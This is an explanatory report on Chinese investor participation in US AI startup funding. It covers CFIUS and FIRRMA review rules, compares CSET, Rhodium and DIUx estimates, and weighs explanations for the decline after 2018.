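# Chinese investor participation in US AI startup funding

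## How venture funding works and what US law reviews

Chinese investors bought into many American technology startups in the second half of the 2010s, including artificial intelligence companies. Analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and at the research firm Rhodium Group tried to measure how much of the funding for US AI startups came from deals that included a Chinese investor. Meanwhile, officials in Washington debated whether such investment endangered national security, and in August 2018 Congress widened the government's power to review it.

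Kagan, Gelles and Arnold argue in *From China to San Francisco* (2021), a CSET brief, that investors can have some influence over technology that matters to national security because private companies do most of the AI work in the United States. Many investors want only a return, they write, but some can use their position to get private technical information, and the Chinese government has an explicit strategy of investing in foreign AI companies. They found that a fifth of 177 leading US AI startups had at least one Chinese investor, but could not tell whether those investors were motivated by profit or strategy.

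### Rounds, stakes and funds

A startup that needs money usually sells new shares in a funding round, and several investors commonly buy in the same round. *Two-Way Street*, Rhodium's survey of US-China investment (Hanemann, Rosen and colleagues, 2019), describes venture capital as early-stage money that generally buys a minority of the shares. The first rounds, called seed rounds, go to companies that may have no revenue, and later rounds pay for expansion.

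Suppose investors agree that a startup is worth $80 million before a round, and four of them invest $5 million each. The company is now worth $100 million. Each new investor holds 5 percent, and the founders and earlier backers hold the remaining 80 percent. If one of the four is Chinese, the round has Chinese participation, even though the other three supplied three quarters of the new money. The term means only that at least one investor in the round counts as Chinese, whatever the size of the stake.

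Many of these investors are funds. The firm that runs a venture fund, called the general partner, raises the money, picks the startups and takes the board seats. The pension funds, universities, companies and rich families that supply the money are called limited partners. They do not choose the investments, and a startup may never learn who they are. Chinese money can therefore reach a startup directly, when a Chinese fund or company buys shares, or indirectly, when a Chinese limited partner puts money into an American fund. US law treats these two routes very differently.

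Venture investors negotiate for rights beyond their shareholder votes. An investor with 5 percent of the votes can decide almost nothing at a shareholders' meeting but may get a board seat, with a say in budgets, the choice of chief executive and any sale of the company. A smaller investor may settle for an observer, who attends board meetings and reads the same papers but cannot vote. Some investors see technical plans before they commit, or negotiate a right to approve certain decisions. All of this depends on the contract, so the size of a stake does not reliably indicate what its owner can learn.

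Hanemann and colleagues sort the Chinese investors by type of owner. The main kinds, with one of their examples for each, are these:

| Kind of investor | Example |
|---|---|
| Private venture fund | ZhenFund, a seed-stage fund that Bob Xu and Victor Wang founded in 2011 |
| Technology company | Tencent, the internet conglomerate |
| Company's venture arm | 6 Dimensions Capital, which belongs to the biopharmaceutical firm WuXi AppTec |
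| State-owned firm | Kaistar Lighting, a provincial state enterprise in Xiamen |
| Government fund | Sino IC Capital, manager of China's $22 billion national chip fund |
| Individual | Huateng Ma, co-founder and chief executive of Tencent |

In 89 percent of the US rounds with Chinese participation from 2000 to 2018, every Chinese investor was private. State-owned investors took part in the other 11 percent. Private ownership does not establish an investor's motives, and Hanemann and colleagues think both government policy and commercial motives shaped the choices of Chinese venture investors. Chinese investors can also be based outside China. SAIC Capital, a venture arm of the state-owned carmaker SAIC, has its office in Michigan.

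### Review before 2018

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments, chaired by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments for national security risk. It can clear a deal, demand conditions, or send it to the President, who can block it. Blocks are rare, and Kagan and colleagues cite five in thirty years, though some investors probably withdrew when they expected one.

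Before 2018 the committee could review only deals that might give a foreigner control of a US business. Control meant the power to decide important matters at the company, with or without a majority of the shares. That was a fairly low bar, and some investors later complained to the Treasury that it was too low. Even so, an ordinary venture investor with 5 percent and one board seat among seven did not meet it. The regulations also excluded stakes of 10 percent or less that the buyer held purely as a passive investment. Hanemann and colleagues call this the traditional 10 percent threshold, which simplifies it a little, because the old law covered a 9 percent holder with real power over the company but not a 15 percent holder without such power.

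Filing was also voluntary, so the parties to a small deal had little reason to approach the committee. Hanemann and colleagues judge that, as a result, screeners left Chinese venture investment "virtually untouched" until November 2018. Chinese investors kept buying small stakes in semiconductor startups while their takeovers of semiconductor companies fell sharply under review.

### What FIRRMA added

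Congress responded with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which became law on 13 August 2018. A Pentagon study of Chinese venture investment, the DIUx report, had helped make the case for it. The Act kept the existing jurisdiction over deals that give investors control and extended it to some non-controlling stakes.

*Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), the Treasury Department's final rule, describes how the new powers arrived in stages. A pilot programme that began on 10 November 2018 made filing compulsory for the first time, but only for deals involving businesses that used critical technologies in one of 27 listed industries. Critical technologies are a legal category based largely on export controls. The full rules replaced the pilot on 13 February 2020 and extended the committee's reach to infrastructure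 and personal data. Later that year the Treasury dropped the industry list and tied compulsory filing to export licences instead.

Under the full rules, a stake without control is reviewable if it brings the investor any one of three things. FindLaw's *Covered investment*, a copy of the regulation, lists them:

- access to important technical information that the company has not made public;
- a seat on the board, an observer's place there, or the right to nominate someone to either;
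- any involvement, beyond voting shares, in the company's substantive decisions about critical technologies, sensitive personal data or critical infrastructure.

The regulations set no minimum stake for review, and one of their worked examples concerns a 4 percent stake. Financial reports do not count as technical information, so an investor may follow a company's sales and losses without coming under review.

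When a foreign investor takes a board seat without gaining control, the law applies only if the company is a TID business, which stands for technology, infrastructure and data. FindLaw's *TID U.S. business* defines these as companies that make or develop critical technologies, perform certain functions for critical infrastructure, or hold sensitive personal data on US citizens.

Most reviewable deals don't require a filing. *Mandatory declarations*, in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online text of the rule, sets out two triggers for a required filing. Under one, the parties must file if the startup has a critical technology that it would need a US licence to export to the investor, even if nobody plans to export it. To decide whether a licence would be needed, the parties treat the investor as the recipient, use its principal place of business (or nationality, for a person),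 and ignore most of the exceptions that would excuse an actual exporter. They also have to check the investor's larger owners. If a foreign owner holds at least 25 percent of the votes in the investing company, and the startup would need a licence to export to that owner's country, the parties must file even if exporting to the company's own country would need no licence.

The other trigger concerns foreign governments and covers all TID businesses, including those that hold only data. It applies when a foreign state has a substantial interest in the investor (at least 49 percent of the votes) and the investor acquires a substantial interest in the startup (at least 25 percent). Few venture investors buy a quarter of a company at once, so a Chinese state fund taking a typical small stake will usually fall under the technology trigger or under neither.

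When filing is mandatory, the parties must submit a short declaration or, if they prefer, a full notice at least thirty days before the deal closes. Otherwise, they decide whether to file based on how sensitive the deal is, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) explains. CFIUS can still open a review of an unreported deal within its jurisdiction.

The eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds* sets out a separate rule for limited partners. A foreign limited partner may sit on a fund's advisory board without making a reviewable investment, provided that a non-foreign general partner exclusively manages the fund and the board has no control over the fund's investments. The limited partner must also be unable to control the fund in other ways, such as by unilaterally dismissing the general partner or setting the general partner's pay, and must receive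 none of the three things that make a direct stake reviewable.

### Three invented deals

Suppose a private fund in Shanghai bought the 5 percent stake from the round above and received only voting shares and annual accounts. It would have no control and none of the three rights, so CFIUS would have no jurisdiction, even if the startup made something highly sensitive. That would change if the fund later negotiated a board seat, because a change in an investor's rights can bring an old stake under review.

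If the same fund had an observer seat, and the startup designed chips for military satellites that it could not send to China without a licence, the seat would make the stake reviewable and the licence requirement would make filing compulsory. If the startup needed no licence for China, the parties could choose whether to file. In 2019, under the pilot, they would also have had to check whether the chips were for one of the 27 industries. Two of the worked examples printed with the current regulation still depend on that list, which is confusing, but the Treasury Department specified in 2020 that examples do not alter the meaning of the rules.

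In the third deal, the Shanghai investor puts $20 million into a fund that Americans run from California. The American general partner buys 15 percent of the satellite-chip company for the fund and joins the company's board. As a limited partner, the Shanghai investor reads the fund's quarterly letters but has no say in what the fund buys. CFIUS has nothing to review, even though Chinese money has reached a company with export-controlled technology through a larger stake than in either of the other deals, because the American partner controls the investment and holds the board seat. If that partner passes the company's confidential chip designs to the Shanghai investor, however, the investor's indirect stake becomes reviewable and the parties must file for it, although the fund's own purchase remains exempt.

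This distinction makes sense if the danger is access, since a limited partner who gets no information and has no say in decisions supplies only money. But it works only if the general partner keeps the agreement, which outsiders have little way to check.

### Why being an AI company is not enough

The satellite-chip company had to file with the government because of its chips. A startup that uses a language model to sort insurance claims might not have to file, even if it took the same investor and gave it the same observer seat.

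The reason is the definition of critical technologies. The eCFR's *Critical technologies* lists six groups of items that other laws already control: munitions, many of the goods and technologies on the Commerce Control List, two groups of nuclear items, dangerous biological agents and toxins, and "emerging and foundational" technologies that the Commerce Department controls under a 2018 statute. Artificial intelligence as a field is not on the list, so an AI startup is covered through particular items it makes, such as a controlled chip or sensor. Ordinary encryption, which is common in software, seldom forces a filing because the rule exempts products eligible for the standard encryption exception. An AI company with sensitive data on Americans may well be reviewable, but it has to file only if the government trigger applies.

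AI does appear on a different list, the White House's list of critical and emerging technologies. Proskauer's *Implications for CFIUS Reporting and Review* describes how that list names large language models and generative systems. The list creates no duty to file, but Winston & Strawn's *Shining Some Light on CFIUS's Black Box* suggests that the committee's member agencies could consult it when they evaluate filings. The National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body, recommended mandatory filing for every Chinese or Russian investment in an AI company, but the filing rule in force in August 2026 did not require this.

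The closest thing to an AI-specific filing trigger came from export control. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of closed AI models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. Under that rule, a startup with such a model might have had to file before giving a Chinese investor a board seat. But in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later the rule was still formally in place, according to the Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The department has since formally repealed it, as Gayed (2026) reports in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion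 Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter. Even if the entry for model weights survived the repeal, it would affect only a few developers of very large closed models, not most AI startups.

US policy towards Chinese investors has hardened. A presidential memorandum of February 2025 directed officials to use CFIUS to restrict China-linked investment in strategic sectors, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. This affects how the committee handles cases already within its jurisdiction. Recent procedural changes have not altered that jurisdiction, according to Debevoise's *CFIUS Modernization* (2026). They include a new consultation service and a programme for repeat investors that the Treasury has been piloting since mid-2025. In May 2026, the US and China also agreed to set up a joint Board of Investment. The US Treasury Secretary said it would identify non-sensitive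 areas where Chinese investors could invest without a referral to CFIUS, but its scope is still unclear.

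## What the estimates count and what they found

Published estimates of Chinese participation in US startup funding range from about 2 percent to 20 percent. The lowest is a share of all US companies that received venture money between 2000 and 2018, and the highest is a share of 177 prominent AI startups in 2020. The estimates in between are shares of investors, rounds or dollars, and analysts have counted the dollars in two ways.

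Suppose five investors, one of them Chinese, put $100 million into a startup in one round. As is usual, the company announces the total and the investors' names but not how much each invested. Full-round value counts the whole $100 million because a Chinese investor took part, while pro-rata value divides the total equally among the five investors and counts $20 million. The Chinese investor might have put in $60 million if it led the round, or $2 million if it added a small amount at the end. Full-round value is therefore an upper limit on the Chinese money, and pro-rata value is a guess that may be too high or too low.

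### Investors, startups, rounds and dollars

Kagan and colleagues used a 16 September 2020 snapshot of Crunchbase, a commercial database of startups and their investors. They took their 177 top AI startups from lists that Forbes and CB Insights, another data company, published in 2019 and 2020. They compared these with 151 top startups in other industries, taken from similar lists by LinkedIn, Forbes and AngelList, and with all 3,029 US startups tagged as AI in Crunchbase. Every company was based in the United States, was not listed on a stock market and had at most 5,000 employees. They counted an investor as Chinese if it was based in mainland China or Hong Kong.

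| Measure of Chinese participation | Top AI startups | Top non-AI startups | All AI startups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of investors with a known location | 5% | 2% | 4% |
| Share of startups with a Chinese investor | 20% | 13% | 7% |
| Rounds with a Chinese investor | 58 of 679 (8%) | 41 of 671 (6%) | 328 of 6,627 (5%) |
| Full-round value of those rounds | about $3bn of $21bn (15%) | about $5bn of $31bn (15%) | about $7bn of $55bn (12%) |

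These figures cover each company's whole funding history up to September 2020. A few of the investments date from as early as 1998, though most are from 2017 or later.

The 5 percent and 20 percent figures in the first column are consistent because a startup needs only one Chinese investor to count toward the 20 percent. About 50 Chinese investors backed some 35 companies. Even the most active, Baidu Ventures and Tencent, each backed only four of the top AI startups.

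Rounds with Chinese participants made up 8 percent of rounds but 15 percent of dollars because they were larger. Among the top AI startups, they averaged roughly $50 million, compared with about $30 million for other rounds. Part of this difference may arise because large rounds usually have more investors and so are more likely to include a Chinese one. Full-round value then counts all the money in those rounds toward Chinese participation.

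### The claim of a special interest in AI

In their summary, Kagan and colleagues write that Chinese investors are more likely to invest in AI startups than in other industries. Two of their measures support this: 20 percent of the AI startups had a Chinese investor, compared with 13 percent of the others, and Chinese investors made up 5 percent of investors in the AI startups, compared with 2 percent in the others. The amount of money raised does not show the same pattern, since rounds with Chinese participants made up 15 percent of the total in both top groups and the sum was larger outside AI.

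The endnotes weaken the claim further. Kagan and colleagues tested the difference in rounds, 8 percent against 6, and found that rounds for top AI startups were no more likely to have a Chinese investor than those for top startups in other fields. Their notes on the share of startups are inconsistent. In one, they call the difference between 20 and 13 percent statistically significant, but in another they attribute the presence of a Chinese investor to a startup's being a top company, not to its work on AI. A simple two-proportion test on the published figures (about 35 of 177 against 20 of 151) gives a p-value of about 0.11, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

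The number of Chinese investors per startup did differ between AI and non-AI startups, but a few companies had a large effect on that number. Three of the top AI startups, Pony.ai, TuSimple and Kneron, had 28 Chinese investors between them, counting an investor once for each company it backed. All the top AI startups together had about 68, counted the same way. Kagan and colleagues also looked at six leading Chinese investors, including Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, and found that none of them was more likely to back an AI startup than a non-AI one.

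The data support the narrower claim that Chinese investors favoured prominent startups and that prominent AI companies got at least their share of that attention. Even this depends on whether magazine and industry lists are a fair sample of leading companies, and Kagan and colleagues say they cannot be sure.

### How much of the money was Chinese

Crunchbase does not record what each investor contributed, so the $3 billion includes money from the other investors in those 58 rounds. In their 2019 survey, Hanemann and colleagues tried to estimate what the Chinese investors contributed by combining company filings, media reports and commercial databases. They used pro-rata values where individual amounts were undisclosed. If the size of a round was unknown, they counted the round but entered its value as zero.

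Hanemann and colleagues found more than 1,700 US rounds with Chinese participation from 2000 to 2018, in all industries. Most had nothing to do with AI. The rounds were worth $55 billion, of which an estimated $14 billion, about a quarter, was Chinese money. The table above also gives a figure of $55 billion, but the match is a coincidence. That figure, from Kagan and colleagues, is everything that 3,029 AI startups raised, mostly in rounds without any Chinese investor.

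The same survey found that Chinese investors took part in rounds for about 2 percent of the US companies that received venture money over those nineteen years. US investors had backed at least a third of all Chinese venture-funded startups. The 2 percent figure is low partly because it includes all the companies funded before 2014, while four fifths of the rounds with Chinese participants came in 2014 or later. It also counts a two-person startup with a small seed round the same as a company raising a billion dollars.

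The Pentagon's figures are very different. Brown and Singh (2018), in *China’s Technology Transfer Strategy*, known as the DIUx report, put Chinese participation at a record "10-16% of all venture deals" for 2015 to 2017. That range is a share of the money raised rather than of the number of deals, and it counts the full value of every round that included a Chinese investor. Using CB Insights data, Brown and Singh found 271 deals with Chinese participants in 2015, which raised $11.5 billion, almost 16 percent of the $72 billion that went into all early-stage technology deals that year. The share was roughly 10 percent in each of the next two years. From January 2010 to October 2017, it was 8 percent, or about $31 billion of $372 billion.

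A few very large rounds can noticeably change such a total. In February 2016, Magic Leap, an augmented reality company in Florida, raised about $800 million in a round that included Alibaba and one other Chinese investor. Counted at full-round value, that deal made up 13 percent of the Chinese figure for the year.

Brown and Singh also roughly estimated the Chinese investors' own money in 2015 at $3 billion to $4 billion, or 4 to 6 percent of the $72 billion. Hanemann and colleagues' estimate for the same year is $2.8 billion. The two estimates are close, so most of the gap between 16 percent and 2 percent comes from what each percentage measures. Brown and Singh counted the full dollar value of rounds with Chinese investors in the peak year, while Hanemann and colleagues counted companies over two decades. The smaller remaining difference may come from the databases or from Brown and Singh's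 inclusion of Hong Kong.

AI was a minor part of the Pentagon's total. Brown and Singh counted 81 AI financings with Chinese participants between 2010 and October 2017, with a full-round value of about $1.3 billion, or 7 percent of the deals in their count and 4 percent of the value. Financial technology ($3.5 billion) and augmented and virtual reality ($2.1 billion) had higher totals. Kagan and colleagues' count of 328 rounds and $7 billion for all AI startups is several times larger, but it covers almost three more years, when AI companies were raising much more, and the two databases may label AI companies differently.

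None of these studies published a pro-rata total for AI. Hanemann and colleagues sorted companies by what their products are used for, so AI companies are spread across finance, health, cars and other categories. If the one-quarter ratio from their all-industry data held for the top AI startups, about $0.8 billion of the $3 billion would be Chinese money, or 4 percent of the $21 billion raised. This is only an illustration, and the ratio was probably much higher at companies where most of the investors were Chinese.

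Some publications have presented the full value of funding rounds as if it all came from Chinese investors. In an appendix, Brown and Singh compare countries by their investment in US venture-backed companies from 2015 to 2017 and list $24 billion for China, which is the sum of the full-round values for those three years. CSET's 2023 summary of its research on Chinese AI investment describes "funds transferred from investors in China" to US AI companies between 2010 and 2021 as far larger than any other such flow CSET had studied, but a note under the chart explains that the values are for whole rounds and that Crunchbase does not break them down by investor. The ranking may well be right, but the data do not measure how much investors in China contributed.

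CSET was more careful in a study of US investment in Chinese AI companies. It found that funding rounds with US investors raised $40.2 billion for these companies between 2015 and 2021, but said the US investors' share of that sum is unknown.

### Who counts as Chinese

The three main studies also disagree about which investors to include.

| | Brown and Singh | Hanemann and colleagues | Kagan and colleagues |
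|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2010 to October 2017 | 2000 to 2018 | Up to September 2020 |
| Main data | CB Insights | Bloomberg, PitchBook and others | Crunchbase |
| Chinese investor | Based in mainland China or Hong Kong | Ultimate owner in mainland China | Based in mainland China or Hong Kong |
| Main dollar measure | Full-round | Pro-rata | Full-round |
| Separate AI figures | Yes | No | Yes |

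The estimates differ on whether Hong Kong investors count as Chinese. Kagan and colleagues count Horizons Ventures, a Hong Kong firm, as Chinese and found that it had invested in three of the top AI startups and twelve AI startups overall. Hanemann and colleagues do not count firms with Hong Kong owners as Chinese. In 2016, Horizons joined Tencent, Lenovo and others in a $50 million round for Meta, an augmented reality startup unrelated to the owner of Facebook. Hanemann and colleagues would still include that round because Tencent took part, but the Chinese share would be smaller without Horizons.

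Sequoia Capital China is harder to classify. It was based in Beijing, so Kagan and colleagues list it among the most active Chinese investors, with investments in three of the top AI startups. But it belonged to the Californian firm Sequoia Capital, and in 2019 Hanemann and colleagues used it as their example of a US venture fund investing in China. Their 2021 edition names it among the Chinese investors in US startups, in a round of nearly half a billion dollars for the biotechnology company Lyell. Their stated method still excluded funds in China with non-Chinese owners, so either they had revised their view of who owned the fund or the entry was a mistake.

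Sources also disagree about how to classify GGV Capital. Brown and Singh give it as an example of a Chinese venture firm, but in 2021 Hanemann and colleagues described it as a US investor.

*Does Chinese Venture Capital in Silicon Valley Threaten US Tech Advantage?* (2018), an early critique of the DIUx report from MacroPolo, a think tank on the Chinese economy, disputes the report's treatment of HAX, a programme in Shenzhen that helps hardware startups build prototypes. Brown and Singh's report profiles HAX as a Chinese venture firm. According to the article, Europeans founded and ran HAX, and the money came from SOSV, a global venture firm set up by Sean O'Sullivan.

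Brown and Singh write that HAX took part in 14 of the 29 deals with Chinese investors between 2014 and 2016. The 29 matches their count for robotics alone, not the 731 deals they found across all fields in those years. Removing HAX could therefore cut the robotics count almost in half, unless other Chinese investors were in the same rounds, but it would barely change the 16 percent figure.

Sinovation Ventures, the other firm that Brown and Singh profile, is headquartered in Beijing, so a rule based on location counts it as Chinese. MacroPolo reports that its founder is Taiwanese and that the limited partners in its US funds are mainly American organisations. The article's author discloses having worked with the founder on a research project. A count based on the firm that runs the fund would record a Chinese investment even though most of the money was American. Such a count is defensible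 if the concern is access to technology, but it is a poor measure of Chinese capital.

### Which companies count as US AI startups

Some companies are also hard to assign to one country. Pony.ai, a self-driving car developer, launched in China and California at the same time, and TuSimple and Kneron split their operations between the two countries. All three met Kagan and colleagues' test of having a US headquarters, but most of the investors in each were Chinese: 13 of 22 at Pony.ai, 10 of 15 at TuSimple and 5 of 8 at Kneron.

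These three are hardly cases of outside investors buying into an established American company. Leaving them out would lower the share of top AI startups with a Chinese investor only from 20 percent to about 18, because each company counts equally. The dollar share could fall by more, but Kagan and colleagues do not break down the $3 billion by company.

There is also no agreed definition of an AI company. For its list, Forbes required companies to show that techniques such as machine learning were central to their business, whereas CB Insights looked at patents and the novelty of the technology. Unity Technologies is among the top AI startups in Kagan and colleagues' data, with two Chinese investors out of 13, but Brown and Singh describe it as a game development platform. In August 2016 it raised $181 million in a round that included China's sovereign wealth fund. That sum belongs in an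 AI total only if Unity is classed as an AI company, in which case an estimate that counts the full value of each round would include all of it.

### Investors that the counts miss

Every estimate relies on what companies and investors have made public. Crunchbase gave a location for only 919 of the 1,191 investors in the top AI startups. The 5 percent is a share of those 919, and the data don't show how many of the other 272 were Chinese. If none were, the true share would be about 4 percent. Finding the missing locations could raise the 20 percent figure but not lower it, since identifying more Chinese investors can only add companies to the list.

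Some investors are missing from the databases. Gonzales and Ohara (2019), in *Chinese venture investments in the United States, 2010–2017*, built their own count, mostly from press releases by the companies that raised money. They heard of many deals that both sides had chosen not to disclose, and think they missed a good number of angel investors, wealthy individuals who back startups with their own money. Undisclosed investors also distort pro-rata values. If the $100 million round described earlier had a sixth, undisclosed investor, an equal split would give each investor $16.7 million instead of $20 million, and if the sixth was also Chinese, the Chinese part would be $33 million.

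The largest gap in the estimates is money that Chinese limited partners put into startups through American-run funds, which none of the three main studies traces. Hanemann and colleagues exclude it by design, because they classify funds by their general partner. Kagan and colleagues take each investor's location from Crunchbase, which lists a Californian fund as a Californian investor regardless of who supplied its money.

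Gonzales and Ohara counted investments by Chinese companies and by US-based and China-based funds with Chinese limited partners. Their total rose from 21 investments in 2010 to 407 in 2016 and 2017. They could not estimate how much of the money came from Chinese limited partners, because the amount these partners contribute to a given fund is not public. An investment by an American fund with one small Chinese backer therefore counts the same as an investment by a fund with only Chinese money.

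## What changed after 2018 and how much the law explains

Chinese participation in US AI deals peaked before Congress enacted FIRRMA in August 2018. *Tracking AI Investment*, a September 2020 CSET study, found that Chinese investors took part in 5 percent of investments in US AI companies in 2016, the highest annual share from 2015 to 2019. By 2019 the share was 2 percent. Compulsory filing began in November 2018, so it applied for little more than the last year of that period.

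### The fall in AI deals

CSET took its data from Crunchbase and from Refinitiv, a financial information company, and used its own tools to identify privately held companies that focus on AI. It counted private equity deals and acquisitions as well as venture rounds. It assigned each investor to the country of its headquarters and included only investors whose names were public. CSET had moderate confidence in its findings on Chinese investors and warned that this method might miss some of these investors.

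The number of deals seems to have fallen along with the share. Brookings' *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*, an article by Zachary Arnold of CSET, reports 1,412 investments in US AI companies in 2019, 36 percent more than in 2015. Chinese investors' 2 percent share in 2019 would therefore be about 28 deals. The total for 2016 was probably between the 2015 figure, about 1,040, and the 2019 figure, so their 5 percent share that year would be 50 to 70 deals. By this rough calculation, Chinese investors joined about half as many US AI deals in 2019 as in 2016, while the market grew.

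Kagan and colleagues found Chinese investors in 5 percent of all funding rounds for US AI startups up to 2020, the same as the highest annual share in CSET's series. The two figures are not directly comparable because CSET's total includes acquisitions, which usually have a single buyer and so are less likely than funding rounds to include a Chinese investor.

*Quad AI* (2022), CSET's study of AI investment in the United States, Australia, India and Japan from 2010 to 2021, found that the number of Chinese investments in US AI companies peaked in 2017 and then declined. This is compatible with a peak share in 2016, because the number of deals with Chinese investors can rise while their share falls if the total number of deals grows faster. Over the full period, China was still the second-largest foreign investor in US AI companies, according to CSET's *Summary of Quad AI*.

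### Rhodium's yearly figures

Rhodium's surveys give yearly pro-rata estimates of Chinese venture investment in the United States, but only for all industries combined. In the May 2021 edition, Hanemann and colleagues estimated it at $4.7 billion in 2018, $2.3 billion in 2019 and $3.2 billion in 2020.

Rhodium Group revised these numbers repeatedly as it learned of more deals. In January 2019, Reuters cited a Rhodium figure of $3 billion for 2018 in a story that The Star ran as *Chinese tech investors flee Silicon Valley as Trump tightens scrutiny*. Rhodium had raised the figure to $3.6 billion by May, and raised it to $4.7 billion a year later in the 2020 edition, which it produced with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations.

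| When Rhodium's figures appeared | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $3bn | | |
| May 2019 | $3.6bn, over 270 rounds | | |
| May 2020 | $4.7bn | $2.6bn, 261 rounds | |
| May 2021 | $4.7bn | $2.3bn, about 300 rounds | $3.2bn, 249 rounds |

The 2021 edition is inconsistent about the number of rounds in 2019. Its summary gives 305, but the main text describes the 249 rounds in 2020 as a drop of 50, which implies 299.

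Comparing years across editions can give the wrong answer. The May 2019 edition's count of rounds for 2018 was far too low, so comparing it with the 2021 edition's count for 2019 makes it look as if Chinese investors joined more rounds after the law than before it. Two months after publishing the 2018 count, Hanemann, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Sidelined*, counted more than 170 rounds in the first half of 2018 alone. Comparisons of the amount invested also depend on the edition. The May 2019 figure for 2018 ($3.6 billion) and the May 2020 figure for 2019 ($2.6 billion) give a fall of 28 percent, while the 2021 edition shows a fall of 51 percent.

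The fall was also large partly because 2018 was an exceptional year. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations edition describes the 2019 total as on a par with 2015 to 2017. In 2020 the total rose by almost two fifths even though the number of rounds fell by about a sixth. The average Chinese contribution per round rose from roughly $8 million to $13 million, because a few large, late-stage rounds made up much of the total.

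None of these sums covers AI alone, but the 2020 edition reports how often Chinese investors chose it. AI's share of the US rounds they joined was 5 percentage points higher in 2018 and 2019 than in 2014 and 2015. The share for life sciences rose 13 points, and the share for mobile technology fell 11. These shares overlap because a startup could be counted under several technologies.

That increase is compatible with CSET's finding because the two percentages have different denominators. Rhodium measured AI's share of Chinese investors' activity, while CSET measured how much of the AI market had Chinese investors. Chinese funds can put a growing share of their portfolios into AI while taking part in a shrinking share of all AI deals. Rhodium's later period also includes the first half of 2018, before the law passed, so the increase is weak evidence of how AI investors reacted to the law.

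### A trickle or a modest effect

The earliest accounts of the law's effect disagreed. Reuters interviewed more than 35 people in the industry and reported in the January 2019 story that Chinese funding for US startups had slowed to a trickle since August 2018. Four months later, Rhodium Group concluded from its deal data that FIRRMA's overall impact on Chinese venture investors had so far been "modest".

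Part of the disagreement is about timing. Rhodium records an investment when the round closes, and a round that closed in late 2018 may have been under negotiation since the summer, while the people Reuters interviewed could describe meetings that were no longer taking place. In *Chinese investment in U.S. startups peaks but 'tremendous uncertainty' ahead* (Somerville, 2019), a Reuters article on the Rhodium findings, Stephen Heifetz, a lawyer and former CFIUS member, pointed to uncertainty about how the government would interpret and enforce the rules and said that, given this, "it wouldn't be surprising if the effect so far seems modest". The 2018 data also included only seven weeks of compulsory filing.

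Later figures fit neither description well. There were about 300 rounds in 2019, or nearly six a week, which is too many to call a trickle. But the amount invested halved, which is more than a modest change, whatever caused it.

### Evidence that the law mattered

State-owned investors pulled back the most. According to Somerville, they made about five investments a month in mid-2018 and had almost stopped by February 2019. Fuller data in *Sidelined*, by Hanemann and colleagues, show a slightly smaller drop, from a typical 15 to 25 rounds per half-year to fewer than ten in the first half of 2019.

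Reduced participation by state-owned investors could explain a sizeable part of the early decline. The number of rounds with Chinese participation slipped in the second half of 2018, then fell by 14 percent to roughly 140 in the first half of 2019, about 30 below the peak. State-owned investors joined perhaps 7 to 17 fewer rounds than usual, but some of those rounds may still be in the total because a private Chinese investor took part.

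Lawyers told Reuters that a state-owned investor would probably be unable to get approval for a stake in a company with sensitive technology, so the law is a plausible reason for the retreat. Chinese state firms were also cutting their investments in other countries, so it is not the only reason. Hanemann and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to the US legislation.

Private investors changed which companies they funded. Rhodium Group found that Chinese venture investors generally avoided US startups for which the pilot programme would have required a filing. This is the most direct evidence that the law had an effect, because compulsory filing was new. But Rhodium did not report how many deals the investors gave up, and an investor who avoids one startup can put the same money into another. About 40 percent of the 2018 deals were in biotechnology and pharmaceuticals. The law could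 therefore have changed where Chinese money went without reducing the total by much.

The law may have discouraged Chinese investment in AI beyond the deals that had to be filed with CFIUS. Somerville reports that Chinese venture investors were trying to avoid AI, data analytics and cyber security because CFIUS was examining those fields closely. Working on AI did not in itself create a duty to file, so investors who avoided the whole field were reacting to what CFIUS might do. Counting only the companies with a filing duty would therefore understate the law's influence.

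The decline was also specific to Chinese investors. Total US venture funding in 2019 stayed close to its 2018 peak, and Hanemann and colleagues report in *Sidelined* that investment by other foreigners also held up in the first half of that year. This rules out a general slump in American venture capital as the cause. But FIRRMA is not the only remaining explanation, because tension between the two governments and trouble in China's economy also affected Chinese investors in particular.

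### Other causes

Both of CSET's AI measures peaked before the law existed, and the 2016 peak came too early for the law to be a likely cause of the decline that followed. Rhodium's peak is harder to interpret. Its May 2019 data showed the number of rounds peaking in 2015, but the revised data in *Sidelined* moved the peak to the first half of 2018, when Chinese investors put in an estimated $2.2 billion. According to the January Reuters story, investors and startups were rushing to complete deals before the new rules. If so, the law helped cause the peak as well as the drop. Some of the money missing in 2019 would then have arrived a year early, and comparing 2018 with 2019 would exaggerate the law's lasting effect.

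China's own restrictions may also explain the decline. After 2016 the Chinese government made it much harder for companies to move money abroad. Hanemann and colleagues describe these controls as arguably the most important reason for the sharp slowdown in Chinese investment in the United States. Chinese companies announced $145 billion of takeovers worldwide in the first half of 2016, but only $20 billion in the first half of 2019.

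But that judgement rests mainly on direct investment, meaning new facilities and stakes of at least 10 percent. Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from $45 billion in 2016 to $5.4 billion in 2018, according to the 2021 edition by Hanemann and colleagues, but venture investment reached its record in 2018. The controls had failed to stop venture investors for two years, so they are unlikely to explain on their own why those investors cut back in 2019.

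A shortage of money fits the dates better. China's technology sector slumped in the second half of 2018, just as FIRRMA passed. *Sidelined* cites figures from PitchBook, a data company, showing that startups in China raised $61 billion in the first half of 2018 and $17 billion a year later. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations edition attributes part of the 2019 decline to this slump, which made it hard for some Chinese venture investors to raise funds. It also names political tension and the new US rules as important factors, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

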